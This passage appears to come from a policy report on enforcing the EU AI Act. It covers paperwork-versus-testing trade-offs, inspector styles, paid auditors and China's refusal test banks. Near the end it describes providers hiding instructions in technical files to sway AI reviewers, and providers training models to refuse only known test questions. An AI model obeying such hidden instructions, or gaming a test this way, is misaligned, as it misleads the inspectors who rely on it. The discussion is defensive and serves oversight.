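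Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, worked out mathematically when it pays an AI company to stop there. In their model, a vendor chooses how open its system is to checking (t) and how much it reduces the risk of harm (e). The customer buys the system only if t reaches a fixed minimum, such as the documents that a tender requires, and then decides how closely to monitor it (m). In their worked example:

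chance of harm = 0.6 − e

chance of usable evidence = 1 − exp(−(t + m))

expected penalty = chance of harm × (chance of usable evidence + Δ)

Δ stands for independent checks that the vendor cannot block. The vendor sets t at exactly the minimum, because once it has made the sale, more openness costs money and makes a penalty more likely.

Suppose the minimum is 0.2, the customer does not monitor at all and there are no independent checks. The chance of usable evidence is then 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 0.18. Reducing the risk by e costs the vendor e²/2, so each further small reduction costs more than the last. The vendor stops when the extra cost equals the saving in expected penalties, which happens at e = 0.18. The chance of harm falls from 0.60 to 0.42, although in this example removing the risk entirely would be worth the cost to society. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance, meaning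 that the vendor meets the visible requirement exactly but reduces the harm less than would be best for society.

Monitoring by the customer helps, but only if the customer can do something with what it finds. A customer that has built its hiring around one product may not be able to leave. The model therefore includes a switching cost, which makes evidence less useful to the customer:

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent checks (Δ) | Chance of harm |
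|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch, no independent checks | 9 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Easier to switch, no independent checks | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Easier to switch, strong independent checks | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With these numbers, independent checks of about 0.42 are enough to remove the harm, however hard it is to switch. In the last row Δ is more than twice that, so the independent checks alone remove the harm and easier switching adds nothing.

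The result depends on strong assumptions. The model has one vendor and one round, so the vendor has no reputation to lose. It assumes everybody knows how risky the product is, which is rarely true of a new hiring tool. It also treats enforcement as a fixed number, but a real authority may be short of staff or have inspectors who defer to the vendor's engineers. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration. They also warn that an audit can become a formality, in which case it adds little to Δ. The model shows that a sensible company could choose paper compliance without intending to deceive, but it doesn't estimate how many will.

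### What to do with 800 inspection days

An inspector can also have good reasons to prefer paperwork. In an invented example, an authority has 800 inspection days a year, or about four full-time posts. Of the systems it oversees, 30% are dangerous, meaning that the authority would order a correction if it knew the facts. Inspectors can read a system's file in three days, which reveals 10% of the dangerous systems they check, or test the system for 40 days, which reveals 70%.

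dangerous systems found = (days available ÷ days per check) × share dangerous × share of those caught

Desk checks: 800 ÷ 3 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 8

Tests: 800 ÷ 40 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 4.2

Inspectors find about twice as many dangerous systems through desk checks as through tests, because they can review 267 files in the time it takes to test 20 systems. An authority that insisted on testing every system would protect fewer people.

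This changes if desk checks catch fewer than 5.25% of the dangerous systems (0.70 × 3 ÷ 40). The authority can make this comparison without knowing what share of all systems are dangerous, because that share cancels out. But it needs to know what share of the dangerous systems its desk checks miss, and it can find that out only by testing some systems whose files have passed.

Suppose that 60% of the files also have a paperwork fault, such as a missing signature, and that inspectors catch 90% of these. In a year of desk checks, they would find 144 files with paperwork faults as well as the eight dangerous systems, so the authority could report 267 inspections and about 150 findings. If it had spent the year on tests, it could report 20 inspections and at most 15 findings, even if the testers had also checked the paperwork. A minister who saw only these totals would think desk checks were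 ten times as productive as tests, although they had found twice as many dangerous systems.

The report would also leave out the 72 dangerous systems that passed their desk checks. Their providers can now tell customers that the authority looked at the file and raised no safety objections. This is very weak evidence of safety, because if inspectors raise no false alarms, a system that passes a desk check still has a 28% chance of being dangerous, compared with 30% before the check. Passing a test would lower the chance to 11%.

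Companies will also learn. When an inspector objects to a sentence in one file, a consultant can remove it from the next 50. Suppose the desk checks' catch rate falls by a quarter each year and companies steadily correct their paper faults, but the systems stay as dangerous as before:

| Year | Files with paper faults | Paper faults found | Dangerous systems caught by desk checks | Number found by desk checks | Number tests would find |
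|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 144 | 10.0% | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 45% | 108 | 7.5% | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 30% | 72 | 5.6% | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 15% | 36 | 4.2% | 3.4 | 4.2 |

By the fourth year the authority would do better to spend all its time on tests, but anyone reading its figures would conclude the opposite. The share of files without paper faults has risen from 40% to 85%, and inspectors find fewer than half as many dangerous systems as before, so both figures look like success. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) uses the term "performance paradox" for a weak link between an indicator and the performance it is supposed to measure. One cause it discusses is that people learn what an assessor measures and adjust to it.

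Tests would reveal the difference slowly. Twenty tests would find about four dangerous systems if nothing had improved, and about two if the systems had improved as much as the desk checks suggest. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size in one year.

Giving tests more credit in the statistics would help, provided the authority gets the weight right. A 40-day test would need about 13 times the credit of a desk check to be equally attractive to an inspector with a target. With OSHA's highest weight, seven, desk checks would still earn almost twice as much credit per day. In the first year, however, a weight of 13 would be too high, because desk checks are the better use of time then. An authority would have to revise its weights as companies learn, and most offices are reluctant to change the measure their ministry judges them by.

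### What documents are good for

The AI Act still should not ask for less documentation. A risk log with a name beside every hazard makes someone responsible for each one. An engineer who has to report accuracy for the smallest group of applicants may calculate it for the first time. If a provider lists employment gaps as a risk in March and sells the tool untested in June, an inspector has written evidence that the provider knew of the risk. Haddon-Cave could trace what BAE had left undone partly because the unfinished safety case still existed.

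Even in the model of proxy compliance, a higher minimum level of openness (t) reduces harm. If the customer does not monitor and nobody checks independently, raising the minimum from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the chance of harm from 0.42 to 0.21. The minimum must require real openness, such as access to test data and logs, because extra pages that reveal nothing would not raise t.

In their 2003 article *Management-Based Regulation*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer examined laws that require companies to analyse their own risks and plan how to reduce them. They argued that such laws suit industries in which companies differ too much for one technical rule and the regulator cannot measure results cheaply. Their examples included food safety and chemical accidents. AI fits both conditions well. They also recognised that a regulator that cannot write a good technical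 rule or measure results will usually struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one.

In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear tested the effect of laws in fourteen US states that made factories study their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce it. Most of the laws did not require factories to carry out their plans, so this was close to a test of paperwork alone. Bennear compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without these laws. Factories under the laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than expected without them. The effect lasted about six years and then faded, perhaps because factories made the cheap improvements first.

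The factories reported their own releases, so part of the fall could reflect better bookkeeping. Still, this is fairly strong evidence that making companies plan can change what they do, and it is stronger than any evidence the Nimrod accident provides about safety files in general.

Federal law already made these factories publish how many pounds of each chemical they released every year, so managers, neighbours and regulators could compare the plan with the result. By contrast, the provider of an AI hiring tool has to plan how it will monitor the tool after sale, but does not have to publish how many people the tool wrongly marked down. New York City made employers publish a result but set no minimum for it. An inspector could ask each provider for the same few error rates every year and compare them with the promises in its file.

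Paper faults may also help an authority decide which systems to test. Suppose that 80% of the dangerous systems in the example have faulty files, while 60% of all systems do. Then 40% of the systems with faulty files are dangerous, compared with 15% of those with clean files, and 20 tests of systems with faulty files would find between five and six dangerous systems instead of four. If companies that are careless with paperwork are no more likely to build dangerous systems, choosing systems this way gains nothing. The authority can find out whether they are by testing some systems from each group. It should keep testing a few systems with clean files, because companies will learn to write files without faults.

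## From a finding to a sanction

Suppose the inspector finds two faults in the hiring case. The provider's EU declaration of conformity names an older version of the tool, and the tool is right about only 70% of applicants with long employment gaps. The inaccuracy does far more harm, but the wrong version number is much easier to act on, because the AI Act has a separate procedure for formal faults.

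### Formal faults and systems that present a risk

The European Commission's *Article 83* lists seven formal faults: a missing CE mark, a wrongly applied CE mark, a missing declaration of conformity, an incorrect declaration, no entry in the EU database, no authorised representative where the Act requires one, and no available technical documentation. An authority that finds any of these faults must order the provider to correct it.

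For the inaccuracy, the inspector has to use Article 79 and evaluate the tool against the whole Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. Because discrimination concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also cooperate with bodies such as the national equality authority.

| | Formal fault (Article 83) | System presenting a risk (Article 79) |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority must show | One of the seven faults exists | Sufficient reason to suspect a risk, then a breach of the Act |
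| Time the company gets | Whatever the authority sets | At most 15 working days, or less if a product law says so |
| If the company does not comply | Restriction, ban, withdrawal or recall, in proportion to the fault | Provisional restriction, ban, withdrawal or recall |
| Other governments | The article gives them no role | They receive a notice and can object within three months, or 30 days for a prohibited practice |

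The inspector can prove the wrong version number with the declaration and a screenshot, and the company's data scientists have nothing to dispute. They could dispute the 70% in many ways, for example by arguing that the recruiters on the test panel disagreed with each other about people with long gaps, that human recruiters do worse, or that the Act sets no minimum. If the authority later restricts the tool, the European Commission's text of Article 79 requires it to pass these arguments on to the other 26 governments, and an inspector who could not answer them in the meeting may not want those governments to read them.

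The law also gives an authority less discretion over the smaller fault. The authority must act on an incorrect declaration, but it decides whether it has sufficient reason to evaluate the tool. Yet the provider can correct the declaration in an afternoon and go on selling the same software. A formal order helps applicants more when the technical documentation is missing, because the provider then has to produce a file that someone can examine.

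Inspectors will need the harder procedure, Article 79, first because Article 83 covers little until the high-risk duties apply. Article 79 is already useful because a recital reproduced in Springlex (2024) extends it to prohibited systems and to breaches of the transparency rules that present a risk.

Article 99 and national law set the fines for breaching either article, and national law can also provide for warnings. Both faults in the hiring case carry the same maximum fine, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended this to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks at most €3 million, down from €15 million.

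### How inspectors differ in style

Within these procedures, a lot depends on how an inspector treats the company, which researchers call enforcement style. Around 2000, Peter May and Søren Winter described it on two scales: formalism, which is how rigidly an inspector applies the rules, and coercion, which is how readily the inspector threatens penalties. A single scale from soft to hard cannot describe an inspector who insists on every date in the file but never mentions a fine, because that inspector is high on formalism and low on coercion. In a 2003 study of building inspectors, May and Robert Wood kept formalism but paired it with facilitation, the willingness to help and forgive.

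De Boer's *Street-level Enforcement Style* tested how many scales are needed to measure an inspector's style. In 2016, De Boer surveyed 507 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority, starting with 25 statements about five possible aspects of style. The answers fitted three aspects, and 13 statements were enough to measure them. Formalism and coercion merged into a single "legal" aspect, on which inspectors rated themselves 8.0 out of 10 on average. Their average self-ratings were 7.4 for facilitation and 6.1 for accommodation, which here means taking account of what colleagues and managers think.

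Inspectors who scored high on one aspect tended to score slightly higher on the others. A strict inspector can therefore also be helpful, although some respondents may have given themselves high marks on everything. The survey recorded only how inspectors saw themselves, and companies may see them differently.

### Persuasion first

The best-known advice on choosing a style is responsive regulation, a theory that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in 1992. Under this theory, inspectors start with persuasion, move to heavier penalties only if the company refuses to cooperate, and ease off when it shows good will. The aim is to stop companies that would ignore persuasion without antagonising those that meant to comply. With the hiring tool, the inspector might telephone the provider, then send a warning, then issue an order, and keep the fine and the ban for a provider that still refuses.

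The 2026 amendments give the AI Office a similar sequence for the systems it supervises. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with a company and make the company's promises binding. If that fails, it can impose a fine and then daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which would be €50,000 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €365 million. Articles 79 and 83 do not provide for such a dialogue between national inspectors and companies. Once inspectors find a breach, they must order a correction, so they have to do most of their persuading before they make a formal finding.

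Nielsen and Parker (2009) report in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole. In *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, Mascini and van Wijk (2009) found reason to doubt three of its assumptions: that inspectors can tell which style a company needs, that they can use that style, and that companies understand what the inspector intends.

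The details are in an earlier article in Dutch, Mascini and van Wijk (2008), *‘Vis ruikt nou eenmaal zo’* ("Fish just smells like that"). Its title is a restaurant owner's reply to an inspector who had complained about a smelly cold store. One of the researchers followed 17 inspectors on visits to 106 businesses. Eight inspectors thought most businesses were bad, and four thought most were good.

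In an exercise, 23 inspectors from two teams read the same fictional cases. For one case they chose 11 combinations of measures, from two warnings to fines of more than €2,000. One team imposed a fine in 86% of cases and the other in 26%. The teams also disagreed about whether Peking duck has to be refrigerated, and one Chinese restaurant owner greeted an inspector by asking which team he came from.

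Some of this is the ordinary disagreement found among restaurant inspectors in King County, but responsive regulation adds to it because inspectors have to judge a company's motives as well as its kitchen. The stricter team also had the lower opinion of businesses. Inspectors of AI providers will have even less evidence about motives. A provider that takes five weeks to send its test data may be stalling, or it may have one overworked engineer.

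The companies misread the inspectors too. One snack bar owner chatted pleasantly through most of an inspection, then was fined for one temperature reading and launched into a tirade about the authority and the rule of law. Responsive regulation is supposed to spare cooperative companies this resentment, but Mascini and van Wijk found many cases in which a single warning or fine spoiled an otherwise friendly visit. They saw no sign that the problem was limited to food inspection. However, they studied only one authority, and AI providers with lawyers may take a warning more calmly than a snack bar owner.

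An authority can reduce the differences between teams by deciding in advance when inspectors should move from persuasion to sanctions. In *Street-level bureaucrats and the UK's Better Regulation agenda*, a summary of a master's dissertation, Barton recommends telling staff how often the organisation is prepared to use its heaviest penalties. Without that information, each inspector has to guess whether a manager will support a ban.

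### Advising a company and sanctioning it

Persuasion easily turns into advice, and advice has become much of the job in Britain. Trading standards officers there enforce consumer law for local councils, on matters such as product safety and labelling. For *Enterprise Logic at the Frontline*, Lanzano interviewed 18 people in and around three English services in 2018 and 2019, 12 of them with the title of trading standards inspector. They described making fewer routine visits and giving much more advice than in the past. One called prosecution "always a last resort", and another had spent 20 hours advising a business before prosecuting it.

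The interviewees gave two main reasons. In its reforms, the government had told regulators to be friendlier to business, and budget cuts had made court cases hard to afford. The cuts also led councils to charge for advice. One inspector made ten visits to a business and then had to argue with a manager who wanted to bill the visits as consultancy. An environmental health inspector in the study described "a fine line between being the enforcer and being the adviser."

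Large companies gained most from paid advice. Under a national scheme called Primary Authority, a business can pay one council for tailored guidance, and any other council that wants to act against the business must first follow a set process. Some large firms also hire former officers, which one interviewee compared to "an extra layer of defense".

Lanzano deliberately chose services known for their advice work, so the study cannot show how common these problems are. But *A qualitative analysis of the enforcement of the regulation* also found, from interviews with 20 British officials who police health claims on food, that the officials preferred giving advice to taking enforcement action and felt torn between the roles of prosecutor and adviser.

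AI authorities will also both advise companies and sanction them. The amended Article 70(8) allows them to advise companies, especially smaller ones, and many will run regulatory sandboxes. The AI Office may open a sandbox for the same systems that it alone can sanction. Germany's plans give the Bundesnetzagentur more than twice as many posts for supporting business as for fines.

Suppose an official at the advice desk emails the hiring company in March to say that a bias test covering men and women looks sufficient. In October an inspector from the same authority finds the 70%. To act on that finding, the inspector has to contradict a colleague, and the company will produce the March email. The company could also use the email against an authority in another country, which would have to include it among the company's arguments in any notice under Article 79.

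Advice can prevent a fault before anyone applies for a job. Officials who talk to developers every week also learn how they build systems, which is knowledge that an authority short of expertise badly needs. Lanzano recommends clearer boundaries between advising and inspecting, and public funding for advice so that small firms don't have to pay for it. Having separate staff for each role would be the cleanest solution, but an office with two data scientists may not be able to spare one for each. It could at least keep a written record of all advice, including what the adviser did not check, and have someone else do any later inspection.

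### Lenient or rigid?

Inspectors with little expertise seem likely to be lenient, since they will avoid arguments they might lose. Some of the Dutch food inspectors wanted to impose a fine but dropped it because they expected the office that reviews fines to find the evidence too thin. One generally strict inspector deliberately avoided restaurants that sold Peking duck because the rule was unclear.

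Mascini and van Wijk also cite Keith Hawkins's research on labour inspectors, who prosecuted far less often over long-term health risks than over accidents. The inspectors believed that the health risks did more harm, but those risks were harder to prove. That difficulty, rather than ignorance of the danger, evidently explains their leniency, and it might deter a data scientist as well.

Unsure inspectors may instead apply every rule to the letter. De Boer found that inspectors with more years of service scored higher on facilitation. De Boer also cites a description of newer inspectors as having "a more policing, nit-picking attitude" because they do not yet know which violations they can safely overlook. But the link between service and facilitation was fairly weak, and years of service are a poor measure of technical skill. Someone who has checked power tools for 20 years may be relaxed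 about a missing label on a drill and still be a beginner with an AI hiring tool. Experience also does not always bring agreement. In unpublished results that Mascini and van Wijk mention, experienced asylum officials disagreed about an identical application as much as inexperienced ones did.

Both predictions may be right about the same inspector, who may be lenient about accuracy and rigid about the declaration. An inspector who cannot defend a finding based on the 70% figure can still defend a finding that the version number is wrong. This outcome seems the most likely because the Act's procedure is easier to follow for an error in the declaration than for poor accuracy.

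The share of formal faults among an authority's orders would not settle the question. Suppose inspectors examine 100 files, each with a trivial formal fault and a serious technical one. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Inspectors | Orders on formal faults | Orders on technical faults | Formal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Non-specialists, lenient about everything | 10 | 20 | 33% |
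| Non-specialists, lenient only about technical faults | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Non-specialists, rigid only about formal faults | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| Non-specialists, both lenient and rigid | 80 | 10 | 89% |

A share of 67% could mean either leniency or rigidity, and general leniency would not change it. Researchers need the two counts separately, as well as the total number of faults in the files. They cannot get that total from real cases, because nobody counts the faults that every inspector missed.

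An authority that tests its inspectors with a deliberately flawed tool could add a formal fault to the file and have each inspector privately list everything that looked wrong before choosing a measure. The lists would show whether an inspector who took no action on the 70% had missed it or had noticed it and let it go. These need different remedies, since training might help an inspector who missed the problem but not necessarily one who let it go.

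To learn why inspectors don't act on faults they notice, the authority could promise half of the non-specialists, chosen at random, that a data scientist would defend their findings at the hearing. The data scientist would not help them find faults. If those inspectors then ordered more technical corrections, fear of losing the argument had been holding back inspectors without the promise. If the promise made no difference to inspectors who had noticed a fault, the authority should review its instructions, because inspectors may have learned from them that it prefers advice to orders.

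With 40 inspectors in each half, such a trial would have about a four in five chance of detecting a rise in technical orders from 30% to 60%. Few AI authorities will have 80 non-specialist inspectors, so several countries would have to run it together.

Ordinary records could answer some of the same questions, but only if authorities keep them consistently from the start. When the consumer organisation Which? requested enforcement data from British trading standards services, it received incomplete figures that the services had recorded in different ways. An AI authority could avoid this by adding one line to each case file for inspectors to note which measure they would have chosen if certain of winning.

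## Getting expertise from elsewhere

Few authorities can send a data scientist to every hearing, so most inspectors will have to rely on colleagues, EU experts, company-paid auditors, or tests and software built by others.

### Training and teams

UNESCO, the European Commission and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure made an early start on training in October 2023, when they launched an EU-funded project called "Supervising AI by Competent Authorities". The Dutch authority's launch notice, *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023), covers what institutions a country needs to govern AI and how rules can keep pace with the technology. A roundtable in May 2025, whose agenda is UNESCO's *Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025), dealt with how to build authorities' skills and how to organise the authorities.

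These questions matter most to the people who design an authority. An inspector with a 200-page file needs narrower skills, such as splitting a test result by group and recognising when a group is too small to show anything. A week's course could probably teach these skills. Training 18 inspectors would take 720 working hours, about as long as three or four 200-hour examinations. But inspectors who see few files may soon forget what they learned, and a short course could leave some of them too confident to call a specialist.

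In a joint team, the specialist works on the case with the inspector. Loyens's *A Micro-Level Perspective on Joint Inspections* distinguishes teams within one agency from teams that combine several. Belgian labour inspectors who work together on difficult cases are an example of the first type. For the hiring tool, a team might consist of a labour inspector, someone from the equality body and a data scientist.

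Teams also make better use of scarce specialists. A data scientist who works 1,600 hours a year can examine eight systems alone, at 200 hours each. If colleagues do most of the work and need the data scientist for only 20 hours per system, the same person can help examine 80.

Colleagues may defer to the specialist on questions outside the specialist's field. If a data scientist reports that a difference between two groups is statistically significant, for example, the others may conclude that it is unlawful. In a team from three agencies, each member may also assume that another has checked the employment gaps. Members could guard against both problems by writing down their findings before they meet, as the paired food inspectors in King County did.

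### The EU's experts and laboratories

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel focuses on general-purpose AI, but national authorities can also ask it for help with their own cases.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an authority that wants help from the expert panel must explain the purpose of its request and show that the help is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, taking into account how busy the panel is and whether every country is getting access. If the AI Office asks for more information, the two weeks start when the authority supplies it. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission appoints three experts, and the country may have to pay them.

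If each expert took one task at a time, the panel could handle 20 tasks at once, for 27 countries and the AI Office. Vague requests will probably fail, because the AI Office has little reason to assign three experts to a question like "Is this hiring tool biased?" An authority could instead report that the tool is correct for 70% of applicants with long employment gaps and 93% of the others, and ask whether disagreement among the recruiters on the test panel could account for the difference. An authority that can write this has already done much of the analysis, so the expert panel may be most useful to offices that already have some expertise.

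A laboratory could help with the testing. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 84* requires the Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure", which must also give authorities independent technical advice on request. Suppose an authority sends such a laboratory 500 CVs, each in two versions that are identical except for an 18-month employment gap in one. If the versions with the gap score six points lower on average, the gap is lowering the scores.

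The laboratory cannot tell from this result how much harm the tool does. If recruiters interview everyone who scores at least 70, an applicant who would have scored 73 misses out on an interview by losing six points, but one who would have scored 90 still gets one. The inspector has to find out from the employer how recruiters use the scores.

The authority also has to ask for the right test. A laboratory asked for "a bias test" might vary only the applicants' names and sex, and find nothing wrong. The provider could then show customers a favourable report from an EU laboratory, even though the laboratory had not tested what the complaint was about.

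### What officials can learn in a sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, officials can watch a system while its developers are still changing it. The 2026 amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union require every EU country to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. The rules for hiring tools apply four months later, so countries that wait until the deadline to open a sandbox will have little time to learn from it.

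Officials may need help understanding what they see. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, write that authorities have "limited to no technical expertise in AI assessment depending on the country". The team tests AI systems for companies and is reporting its impression; it did not survey the authorities. It is building software that links legal requirements to suitable tests and shows everyone the same results, but has not yet evaluated it.

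They also explain why technical experts cannot interpret the results alone. An object detector that is 99% accurate may be good enough for a security camera but unacceptable for spotting pedestrians from a driverless car. Engineers can measure the accuracy, but someone who knows how people will use the system has to help decide whether it is high enough.

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) draws on the experience of financial regulators, who have run sandboxes since 2016. Sandboxes can teach regulators about new technology and business models, but they take a lot of staff time and directly help only the companies that take part. Researchers have little evidence of how well they work. Ahern also warns that national sandboxes could interpret the AI Act differently, which would encourage companies to choose the most convenient sandbox.

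Companies join sandboxes voluntarily, and completing one does not mean their systems are presumed to comply. The companies that apply may therefore be unusually careful, or unusually unsure of the law. An official who has spent a year working with six of them may still not be able to recognize a careless company's file.

Officials also have to share what they learn with the inspectors. If an authority keeps its advisers and inspectors apart, the advisers could write a short note after each project on the faults they found and how they found them, leaving out the company's secrets.

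### Auditors whom the company pays

Providers of some biometric systems and many regulated products must hire a notified body. Other providers may buy a private audit to strengthen their file. Notified bodies must be independent of the provider, as Marcelin points out, but the provider normally pays their fees. The best evidence of how this arrangement can affect an auditor's report comes from pollution audits in Gujarat.

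Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

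Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to submit audits and randomly assigned about half of them to new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
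- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked some factories under the old rules. The table compares the auditors' readings with the engineers', in percentages calculated from the study's estimates.

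| Rules | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to engineers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Random auditor, central payment, repeat checks | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, false readings tended to be just below the legal limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range.

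Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. They evidently knew how to measure pollution but had less reason to report it when the factory chose and paid them, so lack of skill does not explain the false readings.

J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the research network behind the study, reports that factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 28%. The dirtiest factories reduced theirs the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme readings. In the year before the experiment, about one factory in ten had its water or electricity cut off. More honest audits might have achieved much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

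Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not measure each part's effect. They argue that the parts support each other, because repeat checks help less if factories can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment helps less if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. In 2015 Gujarat extended the reforms across the state, using software to assign auditors at random. According to J-PAL, factories now pay a fixed fee for audits.

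The AI Act adopts part of this model for systems that the AI Office supervises. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body and can take it away if the body performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but this may matter less because the provider no longer awards the next contract. However, the provision does not require anyone to repeat a sample of the tests, and without such checks the Commission may not notice poor work.

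National authorities could randomly pick one in five of the private audits in providers' files and have someone rerun part of each on the same data and the same version of the system. The rerun should use the auditor's own method first because, while engineers largely agree on how to measure particulates, two honest AI auditors may test different groups and reach different results.

Notified bodies could also lack the necessary skill, which better incentives would not fix quickly. Bodies already approved under product laws, such as the one on medical devices, can assess the AI in products covered by those laws for 18 months from July 2026 if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Codes introduced in the Official Journal of the European Union show which products and AI technologies each body is competent to assess. An inspector can compare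 these codes with the system in the file without technical training.

### A standard test and its known questions

Before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a provider in China has to file it with the internet regulator through the regulator's local offices. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, supports these filings and gives officials and outside testers common methods, which reduce part of the inspection to counting.

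The standard lists 31 types of risk. Testers sample what the model produces, and at least 90% of the samples must contain none of these risks. If more than 5% of a sample from a training data source contains illegal or "unhealthy" material, the provider may not use that source. The service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or designed to produce illegal content, and answer all others.

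Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance vendor, gives these figures for the two question banks that test refusals:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Questions tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Legitimate questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The two banks work well together because a service that passes the first test by refusing everything will fail the second. An official needs no knowledge of machine learning to count refusals, and 300 questions give a fairly reliable result. A service that would refuse only 90% of questions like those in the first bank has less than a one in 200 chance of passing the first test by luck. Sorting the other samples takes more judgement, since two officials may disagree about whether an answer contains one of the 31 risks.

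Companies can prepare for a test like this. The standard itself suggests that providers build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and retest the model after changes. This is sensible safety work, but a provider can also train a model to refuse the particular questions in the bank. Suppose a service has learned to refuse all 500 questions but refuses only 80% of similar ones it has not seen. It would get a perfect score, but an official who rewrote 50 of the questions could expect about ten wrong answers.

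Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so they know the test especially well. They could tell the other drafters what was practical, but they also saw early what the test would reward.

European authorities could build a similar test for hiring tools from pairs of CVs that differ in one respect, such as an employment gap, a foreign degree or a period of part-time work. They could publish the method and a few example pairs, keep the other pairs secret, and replace some every year. Inspectors in Riga and Madrid could then run the same test. But it would cover only the differences its designers had thought of, so inspectors would still need to read the complaints.

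### Language models that read the file

A language model can read 200 pages in minutes and list missing items, contradictions and questions for the provider. If the authority has the test data, the model can also write and run code to calculate accuracy for every group, including people with employment gaps. This may be the most useful help available to an office without a data scientist. The results need careful interpretation. If the model compares 200 groups and flags every difference that chance would produce only one time in 20, it will flag about ten groups even if the tool under inspection treats everyone alike.

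The best models agreed closely with legal readers on the fictional excerpts in *AIReg-Bench*, but the models' effect on inspectors' decisions about real files is unknown. Inspectors may rely too much on software, as the clinicians who read knee scans did.

The order in which the inspector and the model work could matter a lot. Suppose an inspector working alone finds 50% of the serious faults in a file and the model finds 80%. If they work separately and the faults one misses are unrelated to the faults the other misses, together they find 90%. If the inspector reads the model's list first and checks only what is on it, they find at most 80%.

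Suppose the provider has used the same model to revise its file until it flagged few faults, and the model now finds only 30% of those present. If the inspector and the model work separately, they still find 65% between them. An inspector who checks only the model's list finds 30% at most, which is fewer than the inspector would find alone. Inspectors should therefore note their own concerns before they open the list, even if this takes longer.

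Providers could also try to manipulate the model directly by hiding instructions in their technical documentation. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them, some in white text on a white background. An authority can search for hidden text before the model reads the file, and should treat any such instruction as a reason to look more closely at the provider.

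Persuasive writing is harder to guard against because it breaks no obvious rule. A provider may describe a weak test in the confident terms typical of good practice, and a model may then rate the test too highly. Asking the model for numbers instead of a verdict would help. For example, the inspector could ask how many people with employment gaps the test included and which page gives the number, then check that page.

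The authority also needs a suitable model. Inspection files contain trade secrets, so inspectors cannot paste them into a public chatbot. The model's developer may also have a conflict of interest, because it built the system under inspection or supplies that system's provider. The authority could keep the files private by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, but it would need staff who can maintain the model.

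### Knowing when to ask

Almost all outside help depends on an inspector recognising that a case needs it. Officials in New York could have consulted a technology office but did not. If inspectors notice 30% of the technical faults that need a specialist, and the specialist confirms 90% of those, the authority catches 27%. A perfect specialist would raise this only to 30%, but inspectors who noticed twice as many faults would raise it to 54%.

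An authority can also send some files to a specialist without waiting for an inspector to notice anything. If it picked one in five of the remaining files at random, it would catch about 40% of the faults instead of 27%. It could also make consultation compulsory in situations that a non-specialist can recognise:

| What the inspector can see | Whom to ask | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
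| The file has no results for the group in the complaint | A data scientist, or a language model with the test data | It gives the number of people and errors in that group |
| The employer runs a newer version than the provider tested | A testing laboratory | The laboratory's report names the newer version |
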